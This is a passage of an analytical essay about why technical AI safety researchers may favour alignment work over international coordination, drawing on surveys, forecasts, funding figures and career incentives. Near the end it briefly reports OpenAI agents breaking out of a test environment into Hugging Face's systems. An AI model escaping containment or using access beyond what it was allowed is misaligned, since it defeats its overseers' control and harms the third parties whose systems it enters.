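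In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress. This resembles the preference for technical work that critics describe. But more safety research is easy for researchers to support, because nobody would have to stop their work and some of the funding might go to their own.

Opinion may have shifted a lot since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The shift may be smaller than it looks, because "frontier" development covers only the most advanced systems, and some researchers might want to slow that while still wanting faster AI progress in general. Another round of Grace's survey would show the trend better. She ran one in 2024, but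 AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon".

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that AI researchers supported government regulation less than developer safeguards for AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average agreement that governments should regulate such systems now was −0.09, compared with 0.81 among the public. Their average agreement that developers should adopt safeguards now was 0.79.

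The researchers' apparent preference for letting technical people sort things out among themselves may have had more to do with the timing of regulation than with opposition to government. They firmly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems (−1.17), and they were equally neutral about regulating now and waiting until the systems exist or are close. Some probably wanted rules now and others wanted them later, and each group would have rated the other's option low.

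### The missing question about tractability

The picture of technical researchers as dismissive of coordination is mostly wrong about what alignment researchers want, at least those AE Studio reached. Whether it is right about what technical researchers think is possible remains largely untested. No survey of them seems to have asked how much more likely extra effort would make an international agreement, or how that compares with what the same effort would achieve in alignment.

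*Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 AI safety experts to imagine that their community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done. Eight stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation, although two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. The experts probably would not have named regulation so often if they thought politics was hopeless. But they mostly meant safety testing before a company releases a model, which one country can require on its own.

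The interviewer also asked which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most. Six people chose reverse-engineering neural networks, four chose tests of models' behaviour, and four chose governance research or technical work that supports it. Technical work was the more common choice, but a question that asks first about research directions tends to produce that result.

Three of the interviewees thought AI safety had historically underrated policy and public outreach. One, Jamie Bernardi, blamed mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, blamed motivated reasoning, saying people wanted the work they already enjoyed to be the best way to save the world. Both were describing other people's motives, and Elmore's own work depends on outreach being worthwhile.

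David Krueger, who later worked on the interviews about red lines, told the same interviewer that humanity was "really bad" at global coordination and that this was the fundamental problem. He pointed to climate change, where decades of scientific agreement had not led to effective joint action. He still wanted more work that would show policymakers why AI needs governing, so asking him only about the chance of success would have missed part of his view.

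Grace and colleagues have already asked similar questions about alignment, after describing Russell's concern that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The survey did not include matching questions about international limits on AI, so nobody can compare one person's answers on the two topics.

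*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks they see and which remedies they find most promising, and expects many answers to conflict. Even this survey would not measure tractability if respondents took "promising" to mean likely to succeed.

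## Comparisons of technical experts with policy experts

If a computer science education makes people too pessimistic about politics, computer scientists and policy specialists should answer the same political question differently. Several recent surveys included both groups, but most of the questions were about AI rather than governments. One survey of foreign-policy experts did ask about global rules for AI, and most of the experts were pessimistic too.

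### Forecasts of AI progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest comparison, in which experts have been asked for forecasts roughly every month since June 2025. In total, 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Their forecasts included how well AI would do on hard mathematics problems, how much electricity it would use and how many American ride-hailing trips would be driverless.

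The four groups gave much the same answers. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 20, because each test had a 5% chance of a false positive. The excess is hard to interpret because many of the forecasts come from the same question. For instance, members gave low, middle and high estimates of driverless trips for 2027 and 2030, so one disagreement could be counted six times.

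Individual members disagree a great deal. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Disagreement between people accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Profession explained hardly any of the disagreement between people.

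The economists did not stand out from the others, unlike those in Nordhaus's climate survey. Industry staff did not differ much from computer scientists either, although in the interviews on red lines, company researchers expected faster progress than academics did. The panel may have shown less of a difference because its industry group is broader, with only 20 of the group's 76 members working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited to join the panel but only 8% of those who responded.

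Small differences between professions could still exist. A comparison of two groups of 76 people has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 × √(2/76) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. But asking a panel of this size about tractability would almost certainly reveal a gap as large as the 1.13 standard deviations in the earlier selection model.

Murphy and colleagues sorted members by where they now work, so a computer scientist who had moved to a think tank would count as a policy expert. The policy group includes staff of the Brookings Institution, RAND and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The comparison is therefore a better test of the influence of employers than of degrees.

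Many members may also know the same people and read the same things. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition of these ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Giving respondents with these ties less weight barely changed the panel's overall forecasts, but the comparisons between groups use unweighted answers. If the movement has members in all four groups, it may have made the groups' answers more alike.

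The panel's procedures probably also bring the groups closer together. Members see past figures and background information for each question, the researchers reward accuracy, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. These conditions should reduce the effects of ignorance and motivated reasoning, so the same professions might disagree much more in casual conversation. The procedures would suit a question about treaties well, because if computer scientists remained more pessimistic than policy experts after reading the same background, a lack of facts would be a poor explanation.

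Grace's payoff tables imply that people can disagree about whether a pause would hold because they disagree about the technology. If computer scientists and policy experts expect similar AI progress, as they seem to, a disagreement between them over coordination would have to come from something else, such as their opinion of governments or of how dangerous advanced AI would be.

### When a government will restrict a model

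In May and June 2026 the panel's members also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 50% by 2030. The institute, which runs the panel, combines all the experts in this summary, so the figures don't show whether computer scientists expected a later date than policy experts.

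These forecasts are not hopeless. However, a government can restrict a release without any other government's consent, so a member could expect such a restriction by 2030 and still think an international agreement impossible.

Panel members who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also expected the European Union to use powers it would gain in August 2026. Members who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. Both sides' arguments were about how institutions behave, but most of the objections to red lines in the earlier interviews were not. The difference may be because the panel included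 many policy experts.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count for the panel's question because Anthropic had already released both models. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 by 30 June and had also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The panel's members might well give an earlier date if asked again.

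In the same round, members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. The median expert put it at 10% if AI progress is rapid. With Grace's payoffs, AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 45%, so a typical panel member can consistently hold this estimate and expect countries to race.

### What foreign-policy experts expect

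People who know international politics well are not generally hopeful about global rules for AI. The best evidence comes from *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, for which Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and of a network of similar institutes around the world. They received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026.

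Respondents scored how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035. A score of 100 meant that all major countries would follow common rules with ways to enforce them, and 0 meant that each would run its own competing system. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and 52% below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29.

Ignorance of international relations can't explain most of the low governance scores. On a scale from one to five, 73% of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations or global governance at four or five, while 39% did so for technical developments in AI. Brandt and Segal don't break the governance scores down by profession or by knowledge, but their totals allow a rough check. If the number of people who rated their knowledge was the same as the number who gave their profession, 232, then about 169 rated their knowledge of international relations at four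 or five. At most 72 of the 362 respondents gave a governance score of 50 or more. Even if all 72 were among those 169 people, the other 97, or 57%, gave a score below 50.

AI and computer science researchers can't have produced the result on their own either, since they made up only 17% of those who gave a profession. The largest group, at 28%, worked in international relations or security studies. That group is too small for the same check to work, so these specialists could in principle be more hopeful than the other respondents.

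This is a serious problem for the argument that AI researchers are pessimistic because they don't know political science. An individual researcher may still be pessimistic out of ignorance. But if people who have followed international relations for decades are also pessimistic, reading political science is unlikely to change the researcher's mind.

Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and a third worked in the private sector outside AI, so the group is not a cross-section of political scientists. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and some may have overrated it.

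The median score of 29 reflects how far respondents thought the world's rules would fit together, not a 29% chance of an agreement. A respondent could reasonably have given a low score while expecting the United States and China to agree to ban the most dangerous training runs, if they also expected every country to keep its own rules on everything else. Many people who worry about AI would welcome that outcome. More respondents chose a deal between those two countries than any other route to a binding agreement among many countries. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call such a deal a "dim prospect", but that is their own reading of relations between the two countries, not a survey result.

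Nobody asked the respondents how much extra effort would achieve, so the closest evidence comes from questions about events that might change their forecasts. More than 70% thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. A treaty would do so almost by definition, and people should not try to cause an accident. The answers about protests are more useful because campaigners can organise protests. Among respondents, 44% thought large protests against AI would make governance more coherent, while 35% expected them to have little effect.

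So many respondents expect poor governance that quite a few of these pessimists must also think public pressure would improve it. That is close to the view that coordination is hard but worth trying. It still isn't an estimate of tractability, because protests that would help a lot might be very hard to organise.

In the same set of questions, 43% of foreign-policy experts thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents had in mind Cold War arms control, which tried to limit the number of nuclear powers. An alignment researcher asked about a treaty may instead picture every country halting its most advanced projects. The two could give very different forecasts even if they agree about how governments behave.

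### Methods and collaboration

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examined how much different disciplines within AI safety and ethics value research on human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. The study surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Those surveyed included 32 technical researchers, 25 governance researchers, ten who work on ethical or conceptual questions, and 26 sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. The study concerns preferences about research methods rather than views on whether countries can coordinate, though critics might take those preferences as a sign that technical researchers undervalue the social sciences.

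Participants rated how useful human methods (such as user trials) and non-human methods (such as automated tests) would be for studying four risks, including human extinction. Bo and colleagues then modelled how much more useful participants found the human methods. Technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points weaker than sociotechnical researchers' (p = 0.017). Governance researchers' preference was 0.24 points weaker, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

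For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers preferred human methods by 0.74 points. The preference was 0.33 points weaker for future risks. For a serious future risk such as extinction, the model therefore estimates that sociotechnical researchers prefer human methods by 0.41 points and technical researchers by 0.09, a difference of 0.32. On these estimates, technical researchers are almost indifferent between the two kinds of method, rather than hostile to studying people.

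Technical and governance researchers mostly did not differ in how often they study human subjects or how much they would like to. Both were also more likely than sociotechnical researchers to say that uncertainty about methods held them back. If technical training produced a distinctive contempt for softer evidence, one would expect a wider gap between the technical and governance groups.

Governance researchers thought the four risks were more imminent than technical researchers did, although the groups largely agreed about how severe they were. Someone who thinks the harm is close may be more supportive of measures that a government can take now.

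The finding on collaboration fits the critics' argument from unfamiliarity better. Technical researchers reported working with other disciplines less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did (p = 0.001 for both comparisons). People who seldom work with other disciplines have fewer chances to learn what political scientists know. But someone who proves theorems about neural networks may have less need to work with other disciplines, and collaborating with some of them, such as psychology, would not teach researchers about treaties.

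Two of the interviews touch on the larger argument. A governance researcher discussing international politics drew comparisons with large collaborations between countries in earlier periods of high tension. A technical researcher avoided studying people because she wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared that others would dismiss the work as "woman" research. Her reason was about status and identity, not whether the methods work.

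Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from past attendees of a conference that brings the disciplines together, so the most insular technical researchers are probably missing. Bo and colleagues have all done research on human subjects, and they argue that the field should do more of it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a larger group of 272 experts in 37 countries, including both technical and policy specialists. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts rated AI risks over the next five years and said which kinds of organisation should be responsible for reducing them. The answers about responsibility are the most relevant to the critics' claim. If technical specialists instinctively look to engineers for solutions, they should assign more responsibility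 to AI developers, and less to governments, than policy specialists do. The fairest comparison would use the first round, because answers tend to converge in later rounds. Even a clear difference would not show that the two groups disagree about tractability, since a person can hold governments responsible for reducing a risk and still expect them to fail.

### Whose forecasts come true

Different professions can agree and still be wrong. Murphy and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT, in which both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would advance by 2025.

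The small group of experts had expected more progress than the 80 or so superforecasters, so their forecasts were presumably closer to what happened. Knowing the technology may have helped them. That would be a reason to consult technical researchers about how quickly a secret AI project could advance, but not about whether governments would sign an agreement.

Experts no longer always expect faster AI progress than superforecasters do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

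*Long range subjective probability* scores geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage.

The spread of nuclear weapons is a much closer parallel to AI limits than borders are, because it depends on whether states hold back from a dangerous technology. If the specialists' advantage carries over, the pessimism of Brandt and Segal's respondents deserves some weight. But that advantage depended partly on how history turned out. It would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war before then would have eliminated the advantage. The specialists were also compared with generalists, not computer scientists. And someone can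 be good at predicting which countries will build a bomb without knowing how much a negotiator could do to stop them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall in the same 2022 tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The comparison used 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues add that accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions did not correlate with people's beliefs about the long term. A good record on near-term questions may therefore do little to help decide whose opinion of AI treaties to trust.

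No one seems to have compared how accurately computer scientists and policy experts forecast political events, but the panel could make this possible. Murphy and colleagues plan to measure each group's accuracy as outcomes become known, and the question about restricting a model's release should eventually have an answer. A single event might favour whichever group happened to guess an early date, so the panel would need to answer many more questions about what governments will do.

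## Funding, pay and status in technical AI work

If money and status explain why technical researchers neglect coordination, technical work should get most of both. The imbalance in headcount is smaller than critics might expect. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

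The author listed 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed intuitively how many staff it had. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and one found an organisation listed twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. The method also misses people who work on safety only part of the time. Another reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true technical figure might be 50% to 100% higher. The author attributed part of that rise to a new method, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size.

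The fivefold growth in non-technical staff is also doubtful. In the author's own model, non-technical staff grew by about 30% a year, which implies about 230 people in 2022 rather than 100. The model for technical staff, with growth of 21% a year, gives about 340 for that year. By these estimates, the ratio of technical to non-technical staff was 1.5 to one in 2022 and 1.2 to one in 2025.

The two groups are so close in size that one more person is a similar proportional increase to either, so neglectedness hardly favours one over the other. But "non-technical" is a much wider category than international coordination. It includes people who lobby for state laws and people who advise companies on their safety rules. Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on agreements between countries, but there are probably far fewer than 500.

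### Where the money goes

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) sets it beside the other funders:

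| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Many entries are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. Even so, the field's income has probably more than tripled in a year.

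Neither source separates technical work from governance, so these figures don't show how much each receives. The biggest grants Coefficient describes are mostly for technical work. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Astralis, which supports international cooperation in Asia and AI governance in Europe, planned to raise less in all of 2026 than Resolution received in that one grant, though Resolution will presumably spend the money over several years.

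Still, people who want to work on coordination can find support. Jaan Tallinn, who provides about half the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, wants AI speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. A German investor's new fund lists international agreements and verification among its interests, and Coefficient has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A young researcher who thinks treaties are promising could say so without giving up a salary, although they might have fewer employers to choose from.

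Over a longer period, the field has moved toward technical work. *A genealogy of AI safety* catalogues events in the field's history. Foundations and strategy accounted for 67% of these events in 2005–2013 but 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Some of this change may have come from funding, and some from the arrival of capable language models, which gave researchers something to experiment on.

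### Training programmes and the status of research

In August 2025, a graduate of a selective fellowship for people not yet at university argued that AI safety training programmes produce too many researchers. He had spent six months applying for the next step without success. He knew of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, but only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism, surveyed about the skills they most needed, ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement highest.

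He explained this as a self-reinforcing cycle. Fellowships select people for research ability, and those who get in are more likely to stay in the field. They then make up much of the pool for jobs in advocacy or management, where employers treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment. He imagined a promoted researcher competing for a senior management job with an experienced manager from a technology company who had discovered AI safety in mid-career. He thought many employers would regard the researcher as more committed to the mission, even if the manager had started a local AI safety group. Newcomers notice who gets hired and apply for research fellowships themselves.

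A hiring manager replied that they would choose the researcher, but for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. They had also hired several people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either candidate. They thought strategic leadership was probably the highest-status role in the community, with policy expertise close behind. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed that technical training was difficult. They had once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all the students dropped out.

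These replies weaken the argument about status, at least for jobs that involve choosing between technical projects. They are less persuasive for campaigners and lobbyists, who need to understand legislators more than neural networks. The hiring manager also conceded that research fellowships have an advantage because employers know how to recognise excellence in them. Employers who favour a familiar credential can sustain the loop without believing that researchers make better hires.

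The argument has a more basic limitation as evidence about coordination. Its author counts AI governance as part of AI safety, so his "researchers" include people who write papers about treaties. He compared research with other kinds of work, and only indirectly compared technical fields with political ones.

According to an April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish technical research fellowships that year. The review also listed 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year between them. The technical side may train about five times as many people as the policy side, although it employs only slightly more. The projected number of people finishing technical fellowships in 2026 is larger than the entire field as counted in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. If some of them move into governance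 because they can't find research jobs, they will bring their technical training with them.

According to the same review, most people who run AI safety groups at universities want to become researchers, partly because they study computer science and partly because technical jobs usually pay better. This is evidence that pay affects which careers people choose, which would produce a selection effect. It does not show whether pay then affects what they believe about treaties.

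### What researchers publish, and with whom

Companies can influence the field through what they publish as well as whom they hire. In a 2025 study of safety papers from leading AI companies and universities, Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, had declined. Companies' better access to unreleased models explains only part of this pattern, because they also have the best data on how people use their products.

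Some company research is never published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If other companies do the same, their published work will make their researchers look less worried about AI than they are.

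People worried about company money in universities before the current AI boom. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used grants to improve their image, influence the questions scientists asked and find sympathetic academics. The comparison plausibly explains how funding could distort research. But tobacco companies were paying for doubt about a danger, whereas many donors to AI safety give because they believe AI is dangerous, so their money would probably push researchers toward alarm.

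Collaboration can also show whom researchers have reason to please. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify papers on AI safety, which they associate with technical guarantees and existential risk, and on AI ethics, which they associate with fairness, accountability and present harms. They then mapped co-authorship and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

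That figure should be read with caution. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These percentages imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the fields, so 83% of links (4.9 of every 5.9) stay inside one field. This calculation allows for only two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects. It must either assign each of those authors to one field or leave them out, and leaving them out would ignore the people most likely to connect the two fields.

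The separation is still real among the authors in Roytburg and Miller's study. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the co-author links would have stayed within a single field. The claim that a small elite holds the fields together has weaker support. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of this concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers.

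None of the 12 conferences is a political science conference, so the study can't show how often alignment researchers work with people who study treaties. A machine-learning researcher who wrote about arms control for a political science journal would not appear as a bridge. Such an article would also do little for the researcher's reputation in machine learning, where a conference paper counts for much more.

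### Salaries, shares and donors

Pay differs much more between companies and universities than between safety research and other technical work. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Shares can be worth far more than a salary. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic went public at $83 a share on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. By 4 December its share price was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

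If an employee holds $2 million of shares in an AI company and thinks a treaty to slow AI would cut the share price by 30%, they would expect the treaty to cost them $600,000. They don't have to be greedy to notice this. Safety researchers at the company may hold shares too, like the engineers. One critic within effective altruism wrote, without giving any evidence, that even people working in AI safety had made tens of millions of dollars.

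The effect of a treaty on share prices isn't obvious, however. Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022 that big companies might welcome rules that keep out smaller rivals. A limit on new training runs could likewise protect the companies that already have the best models, at least while customers keep paying for them. Shareholders would then have reason to support such a limit but oppose an agreement that also restricted the sale of existing models. Staff can also sell their shares once they are free to do so, and those who have sold them all no longer have this reason to fear a slowdown, though their colleagues may.

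Donors' shares could matter even more in future. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the planned share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The estimate covers the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, and 5% of that $37 billion would equal the total that the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

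TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on the companies' value. If AI shares fell, funding for safety work would fall too, perhaps when the public most wanted that work. Grant-funded researchers would also have a stake in AI companies' success, even if they owned no shares. A nonprofit whose donors hold Anthropic stock might hesitate to campaign for a treaty that would halve the donors' wealth.

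Coefficient, the largest funder, is for now fairly well protected from financial interests in AI companies. Its money still comes overwhelmingly from Facebook, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it now gives its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest. Astralis goes further and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. But Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Its future donors could therefore have a financial interest in AI companies even if Coefficient gives away its own stakes.

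The other main channel is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. The programme's stated priorities are defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, and they do not include international limits on AI development.

### Which way the incentives point

A funded alignment researcher does best if donors think that the problem is unsolved and that more work would help. Donors have little reason to give a laboratory a grant if they believe its work would raise alignment's chance of success only from 95% to 95.1%, or from 1% to 1.1%. The laboratory is most likely to get the grant if they expect a rise from something like 40% to 50%. Its staff therefore have an interest in overrating how tractable their own work is, and in avoiding both confidence and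 despair about alignment as a whole.

Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, that the time to automate such research has come, and that funders should therefore be more ambitious. The argument may well be correct, and AI systems have become good at mathematics. But the text can't show whether Resolution was motivated by conviction or financial interest, because an organisation with either motive would make the same argument.

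This incentive concerns alignment and has no direct bearing on coordination. Researchers gain by disparaging treaties only if treaty work competes with theirs for money. This might happen when a funder has a fixed budget, but budgets are now growing quickly, and Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. A slowdown could even benefit alignment researchers at nonprofits by giving them more years in which the problem was urgent and unsolved. Their financial interest would then favour a pause, unless their donors' wealth depended on AI shares.

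People who hold company shares mostly have the opposite interest, since they gain if development continues. If money influences opinions, staff with large shareholdings should be less supportive of a slowdown than grant-funded researchers are. AE Studio's survey found majority support for a slowdown among researchers with grants, which fits this prediction. But the survey reported no separate result for company staff, so the finding also fits the simpler explanation that alignment researchers are worried about AI.

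Concern for status could turn people against coordination even where money doesn't. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, describes a San Francisco Bay Area community where researchers have close friends and partners in the AI companies, and warns that people may mistake groupthink for truth. Someone in that community who campaigned against the companies could lose friends before losing a grant.

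In a 2026 online discussion, a former OpenAI researcher made the related complaint that nobody was psychologically capable of turning one leading group of Berkeley researchers toward a plan as strange and risky as all-out campaigning for a pause. He attributed this to the researchers' habit of looking for small improvements, not to their salaries. Another participant disagreed, saying that at least one prominent member would hold a placard outside OpenAI and urge others to join if he thought it was right. Both were guessing how other people would act in a hypothetical situation.

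A researcher from a group in Prague described a different problem with status. He said people get hardly any credit for what they decide not to do. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group chose not to publish these ideas and worked on theory instead. He thought publishing would have made it larger, richer and more famous. Over the next two years, it had trouble keeping people and raising money. He also thought that people in such situations gradually come to believe whatever justifies the rewarded choice, and that being intelligent only makes their justifications better.

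People who work for restraint in AI development also have trouble demonstrating their success. If a treaty prevents a dangerous project, its supporters can't prove that the project would have caused a disaster, whereas an alignment researcher can point to a published method. This difference could lower the status of work on coordination, even among people who think coordination would work.

### Researchers who acted against their interests

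Some researchers have reached conclusions that threatened their own jobs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso had worked at the nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI. Neither was short of money. Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36 million that November, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments FAR.AI obtained in 2025.

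Garriga-Alonso left because he thought alignment was going well. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AI systems have turned out to be "really nice and somewhat naive", although he says he is not fully convinced. He told Transformer that models absorb a good understanding of human values from the text they learn from. He also thinks developers can recover from mistakes, because new models cost so much and improve so gradually that no single one will suddenly be able to take over. In his view, this lets people learn from each failure and correct the next model.

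He did not think everyone should stop. In a reply to a researcher at Anthropic, he wrote that the company's work was a large part of the reason for his optimism and that it should continue. He thought the world would be in terrible shape if everybody quit, but current levels of investment seemed to be enough, so "the rest of us should go do something else". He expected that alignment would probably succeed and that an extra person would add little. The second is a judgment about tractability, and a funded researcher has a financial reason to avoid that conclusion.

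The case shows that a researcher can resist the incentive, but he may not have given up much, since people with his skills can usually find another well-paid job in AI. His view would be convenient for someone who wanted to join an AI company, because it makes building more capable systems seem less dangerous, though there is no sign that this was his motive. Hope about treaties was not his reason for leaving. Surveys of working alignment researchers will now leave out an optimist, just as they leave out pessimists who have quit.

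David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, had a similar change of mind. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research made no further progress. A lower estimate weakens the case for his own field, although a 5% chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of research.

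Transformer also asked researchers who have stayed. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agreed that supervising systems smarter than people is the crucial untested problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that existing methods of supervision had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down once models became far more capable than people. All three work for organisations that benefit if alignment looks promising and unfinished, but they also gave a specific reason that doesn't depend on their jobs. Later events have supported their view to some extent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

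Greenblatt, a technical researcher at a well-funded alignment organisation, treats international coordination as one of the things that would make the most difference to existential risk from misalignment. He has written that people could reduce this risk to 7% if there were the political will for such coordination and for heavy investment in safety, and he says the risk is "very elastic" to how hard people try. Critics would expect someone in his position to dismiss coordination.

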